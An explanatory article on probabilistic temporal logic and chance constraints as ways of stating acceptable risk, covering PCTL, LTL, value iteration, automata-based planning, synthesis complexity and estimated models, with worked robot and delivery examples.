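# Probabilistic temporal logic and chance constraints as statements of acceptable risk

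## What does a requirement to succeed with probability at least 0.95 say?

Probabilistic temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing what a system should do over time when chance affects the outcome. A formula combines a description of good behavior, such as "reach the goal without a collision", with a probability, such as 0.95, and is true of a system if the good behavior occurs with at least that probability. Computer scientists first used these languages to check protocols and programs, and robotics researchers now also use them to specify tasks for robots. The chance constraint is a similar, older idea from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. It limits the probability that a plan fails while the planner minimizes cost or pursues some other aim.

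Probabilistic temporal logic and chance constraints both replace a vague requirement, such as "it should nearly always work", with a probability threshold that a computer can check. Two engineers can write 0.95 into the same specification and end up with very different machines, because much also depends on how the planner uses the threshold and which event the probability refers to.

### Models, policies and runs

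Most work on the subject starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with a finite set of states $S$, an initial state $s_0$, a finite set of actions $A$, and a table $P$ of known probabilities. The entry $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example in which a robot starts in the top-left cell of a grid and must visit three goals in order, while an obstacle patrols a fixed loop of cells. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. A move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. A state of this MDP consists of the robot's cell, the goals it has already reached and the obstacle's position. Nothing else about the past affects what happens next.

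A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability distribution over actions, from the current state or the history so far. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which only chance determines what happens next. Each execution produces a run, modeled as an infinite sequence of states $s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$. The chain assigns probabilities to sets of runs, such as the set of runs in which the robot and the obstacle at some point share a cell. A planner can change that probability only by changing the policy, since the slip probabilities are fixed.

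### Describing a single run

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, is a language for properties of a single run. It starts from labels that are true or false in each state, such as *goal* or *collision*, joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (⇒), and adds operators for time:

- $\mathrm{F}\,\varphi$, "eventually": φ is true now or at some later point of the run.
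- $\mathrm{G}\,\varphi$, "always": φ is true now and at every later point.
- $\varphi\,\mathrm{U}\,\psi$, "until": ψ becomes true at some point, and φ is true at every point before that.
- $\mathrm{X}\,\varphi$, "next": φ is true in the next state.

The formula $\mathrm{F}\ goal$ is true of any run that reaches the goal, however late, and $\mathrm{G}\,\neg collision$ is true of any run without a collision. The formula $\neg collision\ \mathrm{U}\ goal$ is true of any run that reaches the goal with no collision before then, whatever happens afterwards.

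An LTL formula φ is true or false of a run and contains no probabilities. Under a fixed policy π, a run satisfies φ with some probability, called the satisfaction probability $\Pr^{\pi}(\varphi)$. An engineer can set a threshold for this probability outside the formula, such as $\Pr^{\pi}(\varphi)\ge 0.95$. Arya and colleagues state their grid requirements this way. With probability at least 0.8, the robot must reach each goal. Also with probability at least 0.8, it must stay out of the later goals until their turn comes. On each leg, it must avoid the moving obstacle with probability at least 0.7.

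### Putting the probability inside the language

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) goes back to Hansson and Jonsson (1994), who wanted to write down properties such as "after a request, there is at least a 98% chance of service within two seconds". It moves the threshold into the formula. The language has state formulas φ, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas ψ, which are true or false of a run. The grammar, as Zhang and Soudjani (2025) give it in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, is short:

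$$\phi ::= \text{true} \mid a \mid \neg\phi \mid \phi\wedge\phi \mid P_{\bowtie p}[\psi]$$

$$\psi ::= \mathrm{X}\,\phi \mid \phi\ \mathrm{U}^{\le k}\,\phi \mid \phi\ \mathrm{U}\ \phi$$

Here $a$ is a label, $\bowtie$ stands for one of ≤, <, ≥ and >, $p$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathrm{U}^{\le k}$ is an "until" with a deadline of $k$ steps. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ". With the new operator $P$, the formula $P_{\ge p}[\psi]$ is true in a state $s$ if a run starting in $s$ satisfies ψ with probability at least $p$, and likewise for the other comparisons.

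The formula $P_{\ge 0.95}[\mathrm{F}\ goal]$ therefore means that runs starting from this state reach the goal with probability at least 0.95. It sets no deadline, so arrival after a week counts as success, and it places no conditions on what happens along the way. It also doesn't distinguish among the unsuccessful runs, which can make up to 5% of the total, so a robot that stops with a flat battery counts the same as one that crashes through a window. PCTL can express deadlines and conditions along the way, so leaving them out is a defect of the specification rather than of the logic.

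Writers of specifications have to consider each property separately. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses a typical pair, $P_{\le 0.01}[\mathrm{F}\ collision]$ and $P_{\ge 0.99}[\neg collision\ \mathrm{U}\ goal]$. A robot that never leaves its parking place satisfies the first but fails the second. The second does not limit collisions after the robot reaches the goal, so it makes the first redundant only if the run ends there.

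A state also either satisfies a PCTL formula or does not, as Katoen stresses in his slides *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. Arya and colleagues describe a controller that visits the second goal before the third with a worst-case probability of 0.793. The threshold is 0.8, so the controller fails, and the system takes several hundred seconds to generate a new one, which reaches 0.822 and passes. People who want the probability itself write the query without a bound. This is no longer strictly PCTL, but model checkers (programs that compute such probabilities, of which PRISM and Storm are the best known) will return a result such as $P(\mathrm{F}\ goal)=0.82$.

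Since $P_{\ge p}[\psi]$ is itself a state formula, it can stand inside another one. Take a robot that inspects a building and then has to get back to its charger, and let *done* be true only at the moment when the inspection ends:

$$P_{\ge 0.95}[\mathrm{F}\,(done \wedge P_{\ge 0.9}[\mathrm{F}\ charger])]$$

This formula requires that, with probability at least 0.95, the robot finishes the inspection in a state from which it will reach the charger with probability at least 0.9. The closest LTL requirement with a threshold is $\Pr(\mathrm{F}(done\wedge \mathrm{F}\ charger))\ge 0.95$, which requires that the robot finishes and then reaches the charger with probability at least 0.95. A robot can satisfy one of these requirements and violate the other, even though they sound nearly the same.

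Suppose robot A always finishes the inspection and then gets back to the charger with probability exactly 0.9. Robot B finishes right beside the charger with probability 0.94, and is then certain to reach it. With probability 0.06 it finishes in a far corner, and from there it gets back with probability 0.89. Robot A satisfies the PCTL formula because it always finishes in a state that passes the inner test. Robot B does not, because it finishes in such a state with probability only 0.94. The LTL requirement applies to the probability that a whole run includes finishing and then recharging. That probability is 0.90 for robot A and 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.89, or about 0.993, for robot B, so A fails and B passes. The results differ because the nested formula measures how often the robot finishes in a state that passes the inner test, and ignores by how much each state passes or fails.

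LTL, however, allows more combinations of temporal operators under a single threshold. PCTL's grammar requires exactly one temporal operator directly under each $P$, so "eventually stay in the zone forever" ($\mathrm{F}\,\mathrm{G}\ zone$) can't be written directly there, whereas an LTL requirement can use it unchanged.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probability of success depends on the policy, so the requirement must also specify whether the threshold has to hold for every policy or for at least one. Someone checking a finished design usually wants it to hold for every policy the design allows, and so checks the worst case. When a robot is given a task, the planner only has to find one policy that meets the threshold.

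### Chance constraints

The chance constraint came out of the oil business. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) studied the scheduling of heating oil, and *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the method in general form. According to a later survey, *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972), Standard Oil of New Jersey had to make, store and distribute oil for a demand that depended on the weather. The team first modeled the problem as a game against nature, but this did not seem to suit the weather, because a worst-case plan treats it as an opponent who knows the plan in advance.

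There was also an awkward fact about the company's policy, which was to supply all demand. A cold enough winter could make this impossible, and the investigators found several occasions on which the company had in fact fallen short. A constraint of the form "always meet demand" was thus both the official rule and one that no plan could satisfy. The team wanted a way to write a rule that holds almost all the time. In the notation of Charnes and colleagues, the problem is to choose a decision rule $x$ that solves

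$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\,f(x(b),b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(g(x(b),b)\ge 0\big)\ge\alpha .$$

The vector $b$ holds the random quantities, such as demand. The rule $x$ turns whatever the planner has observed of $b$ into a decision, $f$ is the cost, and $g\ge 0$ is the condition that should hold, such as stocks covering demand. The risk allowance $1-\alpha$ is the highest probability of failure that the constraint permits.

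When the company could not meet demand, extraordinary measures outside its control took over, so the risk allowance covered cases that somebody else would handle. This matters for later uses, because it is much less obvious what a 5% allowance means when nobody will take over if the plan fails.

Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, applied the idea to vehicles. In their main example, passengers of a small automated aircraft want to fly from Provincetown to Bedford by way of a scenic area. The chance of missing one of these stages must stay below 1%, and the chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone must stay within 0.0001%. Within these limits, the planner minimizes a cost such as fuel or travel time. They argue that MDP methods generally cannot give such guarantees. A large penalty for failure only trades failure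 against cost, so the user picks a penalty and finds out afterwards what probability results. They add that a limit on expected cost restricts only an average, not the probability of a violation.

At least for the MDPs considered here, a limit on expected total cost can also limit the probability of a violation. Let the cost be 1 at the first violation and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The total is then 1 on a run with a violation and 0 on any other run, so its average is the probability of a violation. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Probabilistic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Li and Fu, 2018) uses this kind of counting to translate PCTL formulas into constraints on a planner. For $P_{\ge p}[\mathrm{F}\ goal]$, the step that enters the goal counts 1, every other step counts 0, and the run stops at the goal. The expected total is the probability of reaching the goal. Probabilistic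 temporal logic and chance constraints, which developed in different fields, can therefore describe the same requirement, and planners can move between them.

### Threshold, constraint or objective

A planner can use a satisfaction probability in at least three ways. It can accept any policy that reaches the threshold. It can look among the acceptable policies for the one with the lowest cost, as Ono and colleagues' planner does, or the highest reward, as in Li and Fu's problem. Or it can ignore thresholds and maximize the probability. The last option also appears in operations research, where Charnes and colleagues list models that minimize the probability that cost exceeds a given level.

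The differences appear in a simple case. A delivery robot has a parcel due the next morning and three routes to choose from.

| Route | Probability of success | Time | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.96 | 10 minutes | A late parcel |
| Stairs | 0.97 | 4 minutes | A fall onto a person |
| Detour | 0.971 | 600 minutes | A late parcel |

The specification is $P_{\ge 0.95}[\mathrm{F}\ delivered]$, and all three routes satisfy it. A planner that stops once it finds a route meeting the threshold may return any of them, depending on incidental details such as its search order. A planner that minimizes time subject to the threshold takes the stairs, while one that maximizes the probability of success takes the detour.

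Most people would send the robot down the corridor, which meets the threshold, but neither kind of optimization selects it. Over a thousand deliveries, the corridor produces about 40 late parcels, the stairs 30 falls, and the detour 29 late parcels. The detour takes 590 minutes longer than the corridor on each trip, which comes to almost 900 extra hours of robot time for each of the 11 late parcels it prevents. The maximizing planner still chooses the detour because its objective doesn't include time. The time-minimizing planner chooses the stairs, which save six minutes a trip but replace late parcels with injuries. Its constraint counts both as failures, so it reflects only the slightly lower failure rate.

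No threshold on this formula allows the corridor and excludes the stairs, because the stairs have a higher probability of success. Raising the threshold to 0.965 excludes the corridor but still allows the stairs, and raising it to 0.9705 leaves only the detour.

Adding a second formula does help. If the specification also contains $P_{\le 0.001}[\mathrm{F}\ fall]$, the probability of a fall on the stairs is thirty times the limit, so the corridor becomes the fastest permitted route. This is the best answer to the example, and Ono and colleagues build it into their language. Their flight plan permits ten thousand times more risk of missing a stage than of entering forbidden airspace. But somebody has to think of the fall beforehand, label it in the model and choose a limit for it, and do the same for every other kind of failure that is worse than a late parcel.

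Maximization is nonetheless common, and for a respectable reason: it needs no number from the user. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) relies on the query $P_{\max=?}[\mathrm{F}\ goal]$, the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy can achieve, and its mirror image $P_{\min=?}[\mathrm{F}\ unsafe]$, the lowest achievable probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The first of these equals the ordinary value function of reinforcement learning when entering the goal earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and rewards do not shrink with time. (That last condition is why the detour costs nothing. With even a mild discount, a parcel that arrives after 600 minutes would be worth less than one that arrives after 10, and the total would no longer be a probability.)

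One benchmark of Arya and colleagues uses a mixed form, requiring at least 0.95 times the highest achievable probability, so the threshold depends on the difficulty of the problem. A fixed threshold, by contrast, can be easy or nearly impossible to meet. In their Pac-Man test, the chance of being caught must not exceed 0.56. For games of length 50, the best possible policy beats that limit by only 0.009, and none of the controllers they compared meets it.

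### The probability of what?

In all these examples the probability refers to the whole run. A joint constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong between start and finish, while a stage-wise constraint limits the probability of a violation at each step separately. Planners often use the stage-wise form because it is much easier to compute with. *Planning with SiMBA* (Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian, 2022) describes the stage-wise form as a relaxation of maximizing the probability of success, one that makes planning fast enough for robots with continuous movements.

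Joint and stage-wise constraints need very different probabilities to express the same risk. If each step is independently safe with probability 0.9995, a run of 100 steps is safe with probability $0.9995^{100}$, or about 0.951. A joint requirement of 0.95 over 100 steps therefore corresponds to a risk of about one in two thousand per step. If someone writes 0.95 into a stage-wise constraint, thinking it means the same thing, the probability that the whole run is safe can be as low as $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, under the same independence assumption.

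Real steps are seldom independent, so planners use Boole's inequality to get from step bounds to a joint bound. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities:

$$\Pr(A_1\cup\dots\cup A_n)\le\Pr(A_1)+\dots+\Pr(A_n).$$

The sum of the steps' violation probabilities includes every run with a violation at least once, and runs with several violations more than once, so it is never less than the probability of a run with any violation. With a risk allowance of 0.05 and 100 steps, a planner can allow each step a violation probability of 0.0005, and the joint constraint will hold however the steps depend on each other.

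This wastes more of the allowed risk when violations at different steps tend to occur together. If the steps are independent, the true probability of failure is 0.049, so the planner wastes almost nothing. If all the violations have one cause, such as a compass that is wrong for the whole run or not at all, the run fails with probability 0.0005, a hundredth of what the user allowed. Early planners lost more by giving every step the same share of the allowed risk, and Ono and colleagues designed theirs to divide it unevenly.

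The inequality also quickly shows what separate thresholds guarantee together. The grid robot of Arya and colleagues must avoid the obstacle with probability at least 0.7 on each of three legs. Each leg may fail with probability 0.3, and these sum to 0.9, so the thresholds guarantee only a 0.1 probability of a trip without any collision. (If the legs were independent and each exactly at its threshold, the probability would be 0.34.) They write that a verified controller satisfies all the requirements "jointly", which is true in the sense that one controller meets every threshold, but a single run may still be unlikely to meet every condition.

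Even a constraint on the whole run can have gaps. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) defines the constraint through a total of safety costs along the run, in which later costs count for less:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a step, γ the discount factor, $d$ the safety budget and δ the allowed probability of exceeding it. Discounting is convenient when runs never end, but it makes later collisions count for less. If a collision has cost 1, the budget is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, a single collision at step 10 exceeds the budget, but one at step 69 or later does not, because its discounted cost is below 0.5. With a budget of zero, a collision at any step exceeds the budget.

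A stricter requirement is that the robot have at least a 0.95 chance of getting to the goal from every state it reaches. Li and Fu use the words "from any state" when they explain $P_{\ge 0.95}[\mathrm{F}^{\le 10}\ goal]$, although the formula by itself concerns only the state in which it is evaluated. To cover all reachable states, PCTL needs a formula such as $P_{\ge 1}[\mathrm{G}\ P_{\ge 0.95}[\mathrm{F}\ goal]]$.

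In a finite Markov chain, the stricter formula implies that the robot reaches the goal with probability 1. If the formula holds, there is some number of steps $N$ such that, from every state on the way, the robot arrives within $N$ steps with probability at least 0.9. The probability that it is still under way after $k$ stretches of $N$ steps is therefore at most $0.1^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. The same conclusion would follow if the threshold were 0.01 instead of 0.95. The stricter formula therefore excludes every policy that has any chance of entering a dead end (a state with no way left to the goal) before reaching the goal, even though the threshold of 0.95 appears to allow a 5% failure rate.

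Lastly, the probability can apply to a single uncertain reading. A car, for example, has only an estimate of where a pedestrian is, with some spread. *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015) proposed probabilistic signal temporal logic for such cases. A basic statement, such as "the car is outside the pedestrian's path", counts as true at time $t$ if its probability, given the current estimate, is greater than $1-\varepsilon_t$. "Always" and "until" then apply to these truth values in the usual way. *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic* (Jha, Raman and Sadigh, 2018) takes the same approach with chance-constrained temporal logic (C2TL), whose basic statements are chance constraints. It also redistributes the risk among these constraints to find plans with a better objective value and no more risk overall.

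A formula such as "always outside the pedestrian's path, with ε = 0.05" resembles $P_{\ge 0.95}[\mathrm{G}\ outside]$, but it applies the threshold to each step separately. Over 100 steps, it requires 100 separate judgments, each with a confidence above 0.95. The allowed failure probabilities sum to 5, so Boole's inequality gives no guarantee for the run as a whole. The actual risk may be much lower than this bound suggests, because perception errors tend to persist. If the uncertainty is about where a wall stands, the car's estimate is wrong at every step or at none. The probabilities also differ in kind, because they reflect the car's current estimates and change as it gathers data. A planned path can therefore satisfy the formula now and violate it a second later, even if nothing outside has moved.

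Negating a probabilistic statement can also produce a weaker requirement than the user intended. Ho and colleagues define "in region $p$" as true when the robot is there with probability above $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, "always not in the no-fly zone" therefore permits a robot to be in the zone with probability 0.94. To avoid this, Ho and colleagues add a separate statement, "outside the region with probability at least $1-\alpha$". Sadigh and Kapoor's logic has a special negation that serves a similar purpose. With either approach, a robot whose position is sufficiently uncertain counts as neither inside nor outside.

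The same arithmetic applies to a machine that performs many tasks. A robot that succeeds with probability 0.95 at each delivery has a probability of $0.95^{20}$, about 0.36, of completing 20 independent deliveries without a failure. To have a 0.95 chance of completing all 20, it would need to succeed with probability about 0.9974 at each. Whether that stricter requirement is worthwhile depends on what a failure is. An average of one late parcel in 20 is tolerable, but a robot with a 0.03 chance per trip of falling onto somebody on the stairs has a 46% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent trips.

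*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents built on language models within rules, recommends PCTL bounds because such agents may act differently each time they receive the same prompt. In its example, the probability that an agent accesses data without first authenticating must be less than 0.01, which is written in PCTL as $P_{<0.01}[\neg authenticated\ \mathrm{U}\ access]$. Only one of the studies in the survey treats safety probabilistically, and none applies PCTL model checking to the agents' plans. Anyone who adopts the bound will have to decide what counts as one run. If a run is a session, an agent whose probability is just under 0.01 has about a 63% chance of at least one unauthenticated access in 100 independent sessions.

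## How is the probability of success computed, and when can a threshold be guaranteed?

Suppose a robot has to pick up a fragile object and can keep trying as long as the object is intact. A quick grasp succeeds with probability 0.80, leaves things unchanged with probability 0.15 and breaks the object with probability 0.05. For a careful grasp the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. The specification is $P_{\ge 0.95}[\mathrm{F}\ held]$.

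Let $x$ be the probability that the robot eventually holds the object, starting with the object intact. If the robot always uses the quick grasp, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.80 and returns it to the starting state with probability 0.15. So $x = 0.80 + 0.15x$, which gives $x = 0.80/0.85$, or about 0.941. For the careful grasp, $x = 0.30 + 0.69x$ gives $x = 0.30/0.31$, or about 0.968. The careful grasp meets the threshold and the quick grasp does not, even though the careful grasp is much less likely to succeed on any one attempt. With unlimited retries, $x$ depends only on the ratio of successes to breakages, which is 16 to 1 for the quick grasp and 30 to 1 for the careful one.

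### The Bellman equation and value iteration

The same reasoning works for any finite MDP. Let $x(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching the goal from state $s$ under any policy. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$x(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal state,}\\ 0 & \text{if no policy can reach the goal from } s,\\ \max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

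For $\neg collision\ \mathrm{U}\ goal$, collision states also get the value 0, unless they are goal states. A policy achieves these probabilities if it takes a maximizing action in each state and always makes progress toward the goal. Such a policy needs no memory or randomness.

The usual way to solve the equation is value iteration. The program sets the value of every non-goal state to 0, puts these values into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. After $k$ rounds, the value of a state is the highest probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps. For the grasping robot, the rounds go as follows.

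| Round | Quick grasp next | Careful grasp next | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.852 | 0.920 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.935 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.966 | 0.966 |

The careful grasp is the better choice when the value of another try exceeds about 0.926, because it is then worth keeping the object intact.

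The values rise toward 0.968 without ever reaching it, so the program needs a stopping rule. The common rule is to stop when the values change by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the program above stops in round 4, where the value has risen by 0.009, and reports 0.947. An engineer would wrongly conclude that no policy meets 0.95. The tolerance limits only the latest change, and here the later changes add up to another 0.02.

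Real tools had this defect for a long time. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that PRISM and Storm use value iteration by default and that the problem affects practical benchmarks as well as contrived ones. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that until about a decade earlier, the standard method in popular model checkers gave only lower bounds and had no sound stopping rule. The remedy is to run a second sequence downward from 1. In the example, this sequence begins 0.990, 0.983, 0.978, and after ten rounds the two sequences enclose the answer between 0.965 and 0.969. Checking a threshold may take fewer rounds. The lower sequence passes 0.95 in round 5, which proves that some policy meets the threshold.

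The downward sequence can also get stuck above the true probability. If the robot can wait, which leaves its state unchanged, the Bellman equation includes the option $x = x$. Every number from 0.968 to 1 then solves the equation, and the downward sequence stays at 1. Programs that use this method must first remove such loops from the model. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) instead runs the ordinary iteration, guesses a slightly higher number, and tries to prove that the guess is an upper bound. The guess is valid if another Bellman round does not raise it in any state. For the robot, 0.97 is valid because the careful grasp gives 0.30 + 0.69 × 0.97 = 0.9693 and waiting gives 0.97.

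### From a formula to a goal

Many LTL formulas have no single goal state. Suppose a patrol robot must keep returning to both room A and room B, which in LTL is $\mathrm{G}\,\mathrm{F}\,a \wedge \mathrm{G}\,\mathrm{F}\,b$. Planners translate such formulas into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels of each state during a run and tracks what remains to be done. For the patrol, it needs two modes, "A next" and "B next", and it switches modes whenever the robot enters the room named by the current mode. The automaton accepts a run if it switches from "B next" to "A next" infinitely often.

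The planner then builds the product of the MDP and the automaton. A product state is a pair $(s,q)$ of a robot state and a mode. The robot state changes with the probabilities of the original MDP, and the labels determine how the mode changes. The mode serves as memory, so the policy can take into account what the robot has already done. Without it, a policy that always picks the same action in the same state would always go from the hall between the two rooms to the same room. In the product, "hall, A next" and "hall, B next" are different states and can have different actions.

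Formulas such as $\mathrm{F}\,\mathrm{G}\ zone$ ("eventually stay in the zone forever") are harder to handle, because the automaton has to guess the moment after which the robot never leaves. An ordinary nondeterministic automaton may need guesses that depend on the whole future of the run, which a policy cannot make because that future is still random. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which confine the guessing to a jump from one part of the automaton to another. In the product, the jump is an extra action.

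The remaining step is to find the accepting end components. An end component is a set of product states, with some of their actions, in which a policy can stay forever and can get from any state to any other. It is accepting if it contains a state or transition that must occur infinitely often for the automaton to accept. From any state in an accepting end component, some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. Under any policy, a run settles into some end component with probability 1, and it fails if that component is not accepting. The highest satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, which value iteration can compute.

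If the patrol robot starts below a ramp, it might climb the ramp with probability 0.96 and otherwise slide into a pit it can't leave. The probability of success is then 0.96, provided that nothing can go wrong after the climb. If each round of the patrol instead carries a 0.001 risk of a permanent breakdown, no end component contains both rooms. The probability of surviving $n$ rounds is $0.999^n$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows, so the probability of success is 0 for every policy.

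The automaton accounts for most of the computation, because its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020, *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*). For a fixed short formula, though, the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP.

### Nested thresholds

With a fixed policy, a program checks a nested PCTL formula from the inside out. For the inspection robot, it first computes the probability of reaching the charger from each state and labels the states where this is at least 0.9 as *ok*. Then it treats *ok* like any other label, computes the probability of $\mathrm{F}(done \wedge ok)$ and compares it with 0.95. Each $P$ in the formula adds one such computation, which keeps long formulas manageable.

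The usual model checking of an MDP can use a different policy for each $P$, but a robot has to follow one policy that satisfies all of them at once. For example, suppose the grasping robot, which can also wait, must eventually hold the object with probability at least 0.95 and break it with probability at most 0.02. The careful grasp meets the first requirement and waiting forever meets the second, but no single policy meets both. Even the careful grasp produces one breakage for every 30 successes, so a success probability of 0.95 means a breakage probability of at least 0.032.

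Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL*, stress this difference between checking and synthesis, the search for one policy that satisfies the whole formula. Checking PCTL on a given MDP is decidable, meaning that some program always finishes with the right answer, but synthesis is undecidable in general. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (2006), proved that synthesis is "highly undecidable" when policies may depend on the full history, even for formulas that use only a few fixed bounds such as 5/8, 0 and 1. Even a program that could solve the halting problem, the standard example of an unsolvable problem, could not solve synthesis in this setting.

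Restricting the policies lets an algorithm solve the problem, but it can exclude every policy that meets the requirement. If a robot faces two one-way doors and must end up behind each with probability at least 0.4, it has to choose at random. If a robot must visit both rooms off a hall and picks its actions without randomness, it has to remember where it has been. Memory and randomness can therefore be necessary even without nesting, and the problem is still hard when they are forbidden. Baier, Größer and colleagues (2004), in *Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, showed that PCTL synthesis is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast on every instance is very unlikely. The table gives the main results.

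| Requirement | Policies allowed | Finding a policy |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold on an LTL formula | Any | Polynomial in the size of the MDP |
| PCTL | No memory, no randomness | NP-complete |
| PCTL | No memory, randomness allowed | Decidable in exponential time |
| PCTL with bounds 0 and 1 only | Full history, no randomness | Decidable in exponential time |
| PCTL | Full history | Highly undecidable |

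The other way to make synthesis decidable is to restrict the formulas. Song, Feng and Zhang, in *Planning for Stochastic Games with Co-Safe Objectives* (2015), proved that synthesis with history-dependent policies is decidable for co-safe PCTL, a part of the language that can express reaching a goal. The question is open for the opposite part, which covers safety requirements such as never entering a region.

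Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, made progress there with Continuing PCTL. Its formulas combine labels, negated labels, "and", and thresholds of the form

$$P_{\ge q}[\,\Phi_1\ \mathrm{W}\ (\Phi_1\wedge\Phi_2)\,].$$

The weak until, W, is like "until" except that the second condition need never occur if the first holds forever. Continuing PCTL excludes "or", "next" and ordinary "until", and $\Phi_1$ must still hold when $\Phi_2$ becomes true. An engineer can therefore use it to require that the robot stay, with high probability, in states from which it is likely to avoid a hazard, but not that the robot reach the goal.

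Nesting probability requirements can change which policy passes, even in this small language. In one of their examples, the requirement is that, with probability at least 7/12, the run always stays in states from which the probability of avoiding a hazard is at least 7/12. The policy that best avoids the hazard does so with probability 3/4, but it fails because only half of its runs satisfy the inner condition throughout. Such figures could arise if half the runs led to complete safety and half to a state with an even chance of disaster, which is below the inner threshold. Another policy achieves 2/3 and passes. Similarly, in their test with a robot on a slippery 7-by-7 grid, the policy that was best at keeping out of high-risk states had a higher average risk of reaching an unsafe one.

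The algorithm extends value iteration, which ordinarily keeps one number per state. Because nested thresholds can conflict, it instead keeps a set of combinations for each state. Each combination lists a probability for every temporal formula and the truth value of every state formula. In each round, the algorithm picks a distribution over actions and one combination for each possible next state, averages the probabilities, and keeps the results that no other result beats on every entry. The method is sound, meaning that for every combination in the set, there is a policy that achieves at least those probabilities. The policy uses the current combination as its memory.

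Ohlmann and colleagues also prove that the algorithm eventually finds a policy, provided that some policy satisfies the formula with every threshold raised a little. Without that slack it may run forever, for a reason that ordinary value iteration illustrates. If the grasping robot's threshold were exactly 30/31, the careful grasp would meet it, but the values computed from below would never reach it. The algorithm also keeps running if no policy satisfies the formula, so the user can't tell whether a specification is impossible or just slow to solve. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) proves that even whether any system at all could satisfy a given PCTL formula is highly undecidable, so no program can answer that question for every formula.

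### When the probabilities are estimates

All of this assumes that the probabilities in the table are correct, but they have to be estimated from tests. Suppose the tests show only that a careful grasp succeeds with probability between 0.28 and 0.32 and breaks the object with probability between 0.005 and 0.02. A model with such ranges is called an interval MDP. The robot eventually holds the object with probability 0.28/0.30, or about 0.933, in the worst case and 0.32/0.325, or about 0.985, in the best case. The threshold of 0.95 lies between these values, so we can't tell from these data whether the policy meets it.

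Narrowing the ranges takes a surprising amount of testing. If the estimates come out at exactly 0.30 and 0.01, each can be wrong by at most 0.0055 in the unfavorable direction before the guarantee fails. Wang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, by which an average of $N$ independent results between 0 and 1 lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence in each estimate, that means about 61,000 test grasps. It is cheaper to test the policy as a whole by letting the robot try until it holds or breaks the object, and counting how often it succeeds. The margin is then 0.968 − 0.95, and about 5,900 complete trials, or 19,000 grasps, are enough. (Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, and sharper bounds would reduce both figures.)

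Wang and colleagues likewise avoid estimating the whole model first, since many transition probabilities are irrelevant to the formula. Their program maintains a confidence interval for the best achievable probability. It returns "true" if the interval lies above the threshold, returns "false" if it lies below, and otherwise keeps sampling. They must assume the true value differs from the threshold, because if the two were equal, no number of samples would be enough to decide.

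Some uncertain outcomes have no useful frequency. Yu and colleagues describe a robot on a map of hexagons. When it drives forward, it has probability 0.8 of ending up in one of two cells ahead. Which one depends on its exact position, which its sensors can't determine. Their model assigns the 0.8 to the pair without specifying how it is split between them. A policy meets a threshold only if it does so for every possible split, so each round of value iteration uses the lower of the two cells' values. Suppose those values are 0.99 and 0.90, and the robot has probability 0.1 of landing in each of two other cells with value 0.95. The value of the move is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91, compared with 0.946 for an even split.

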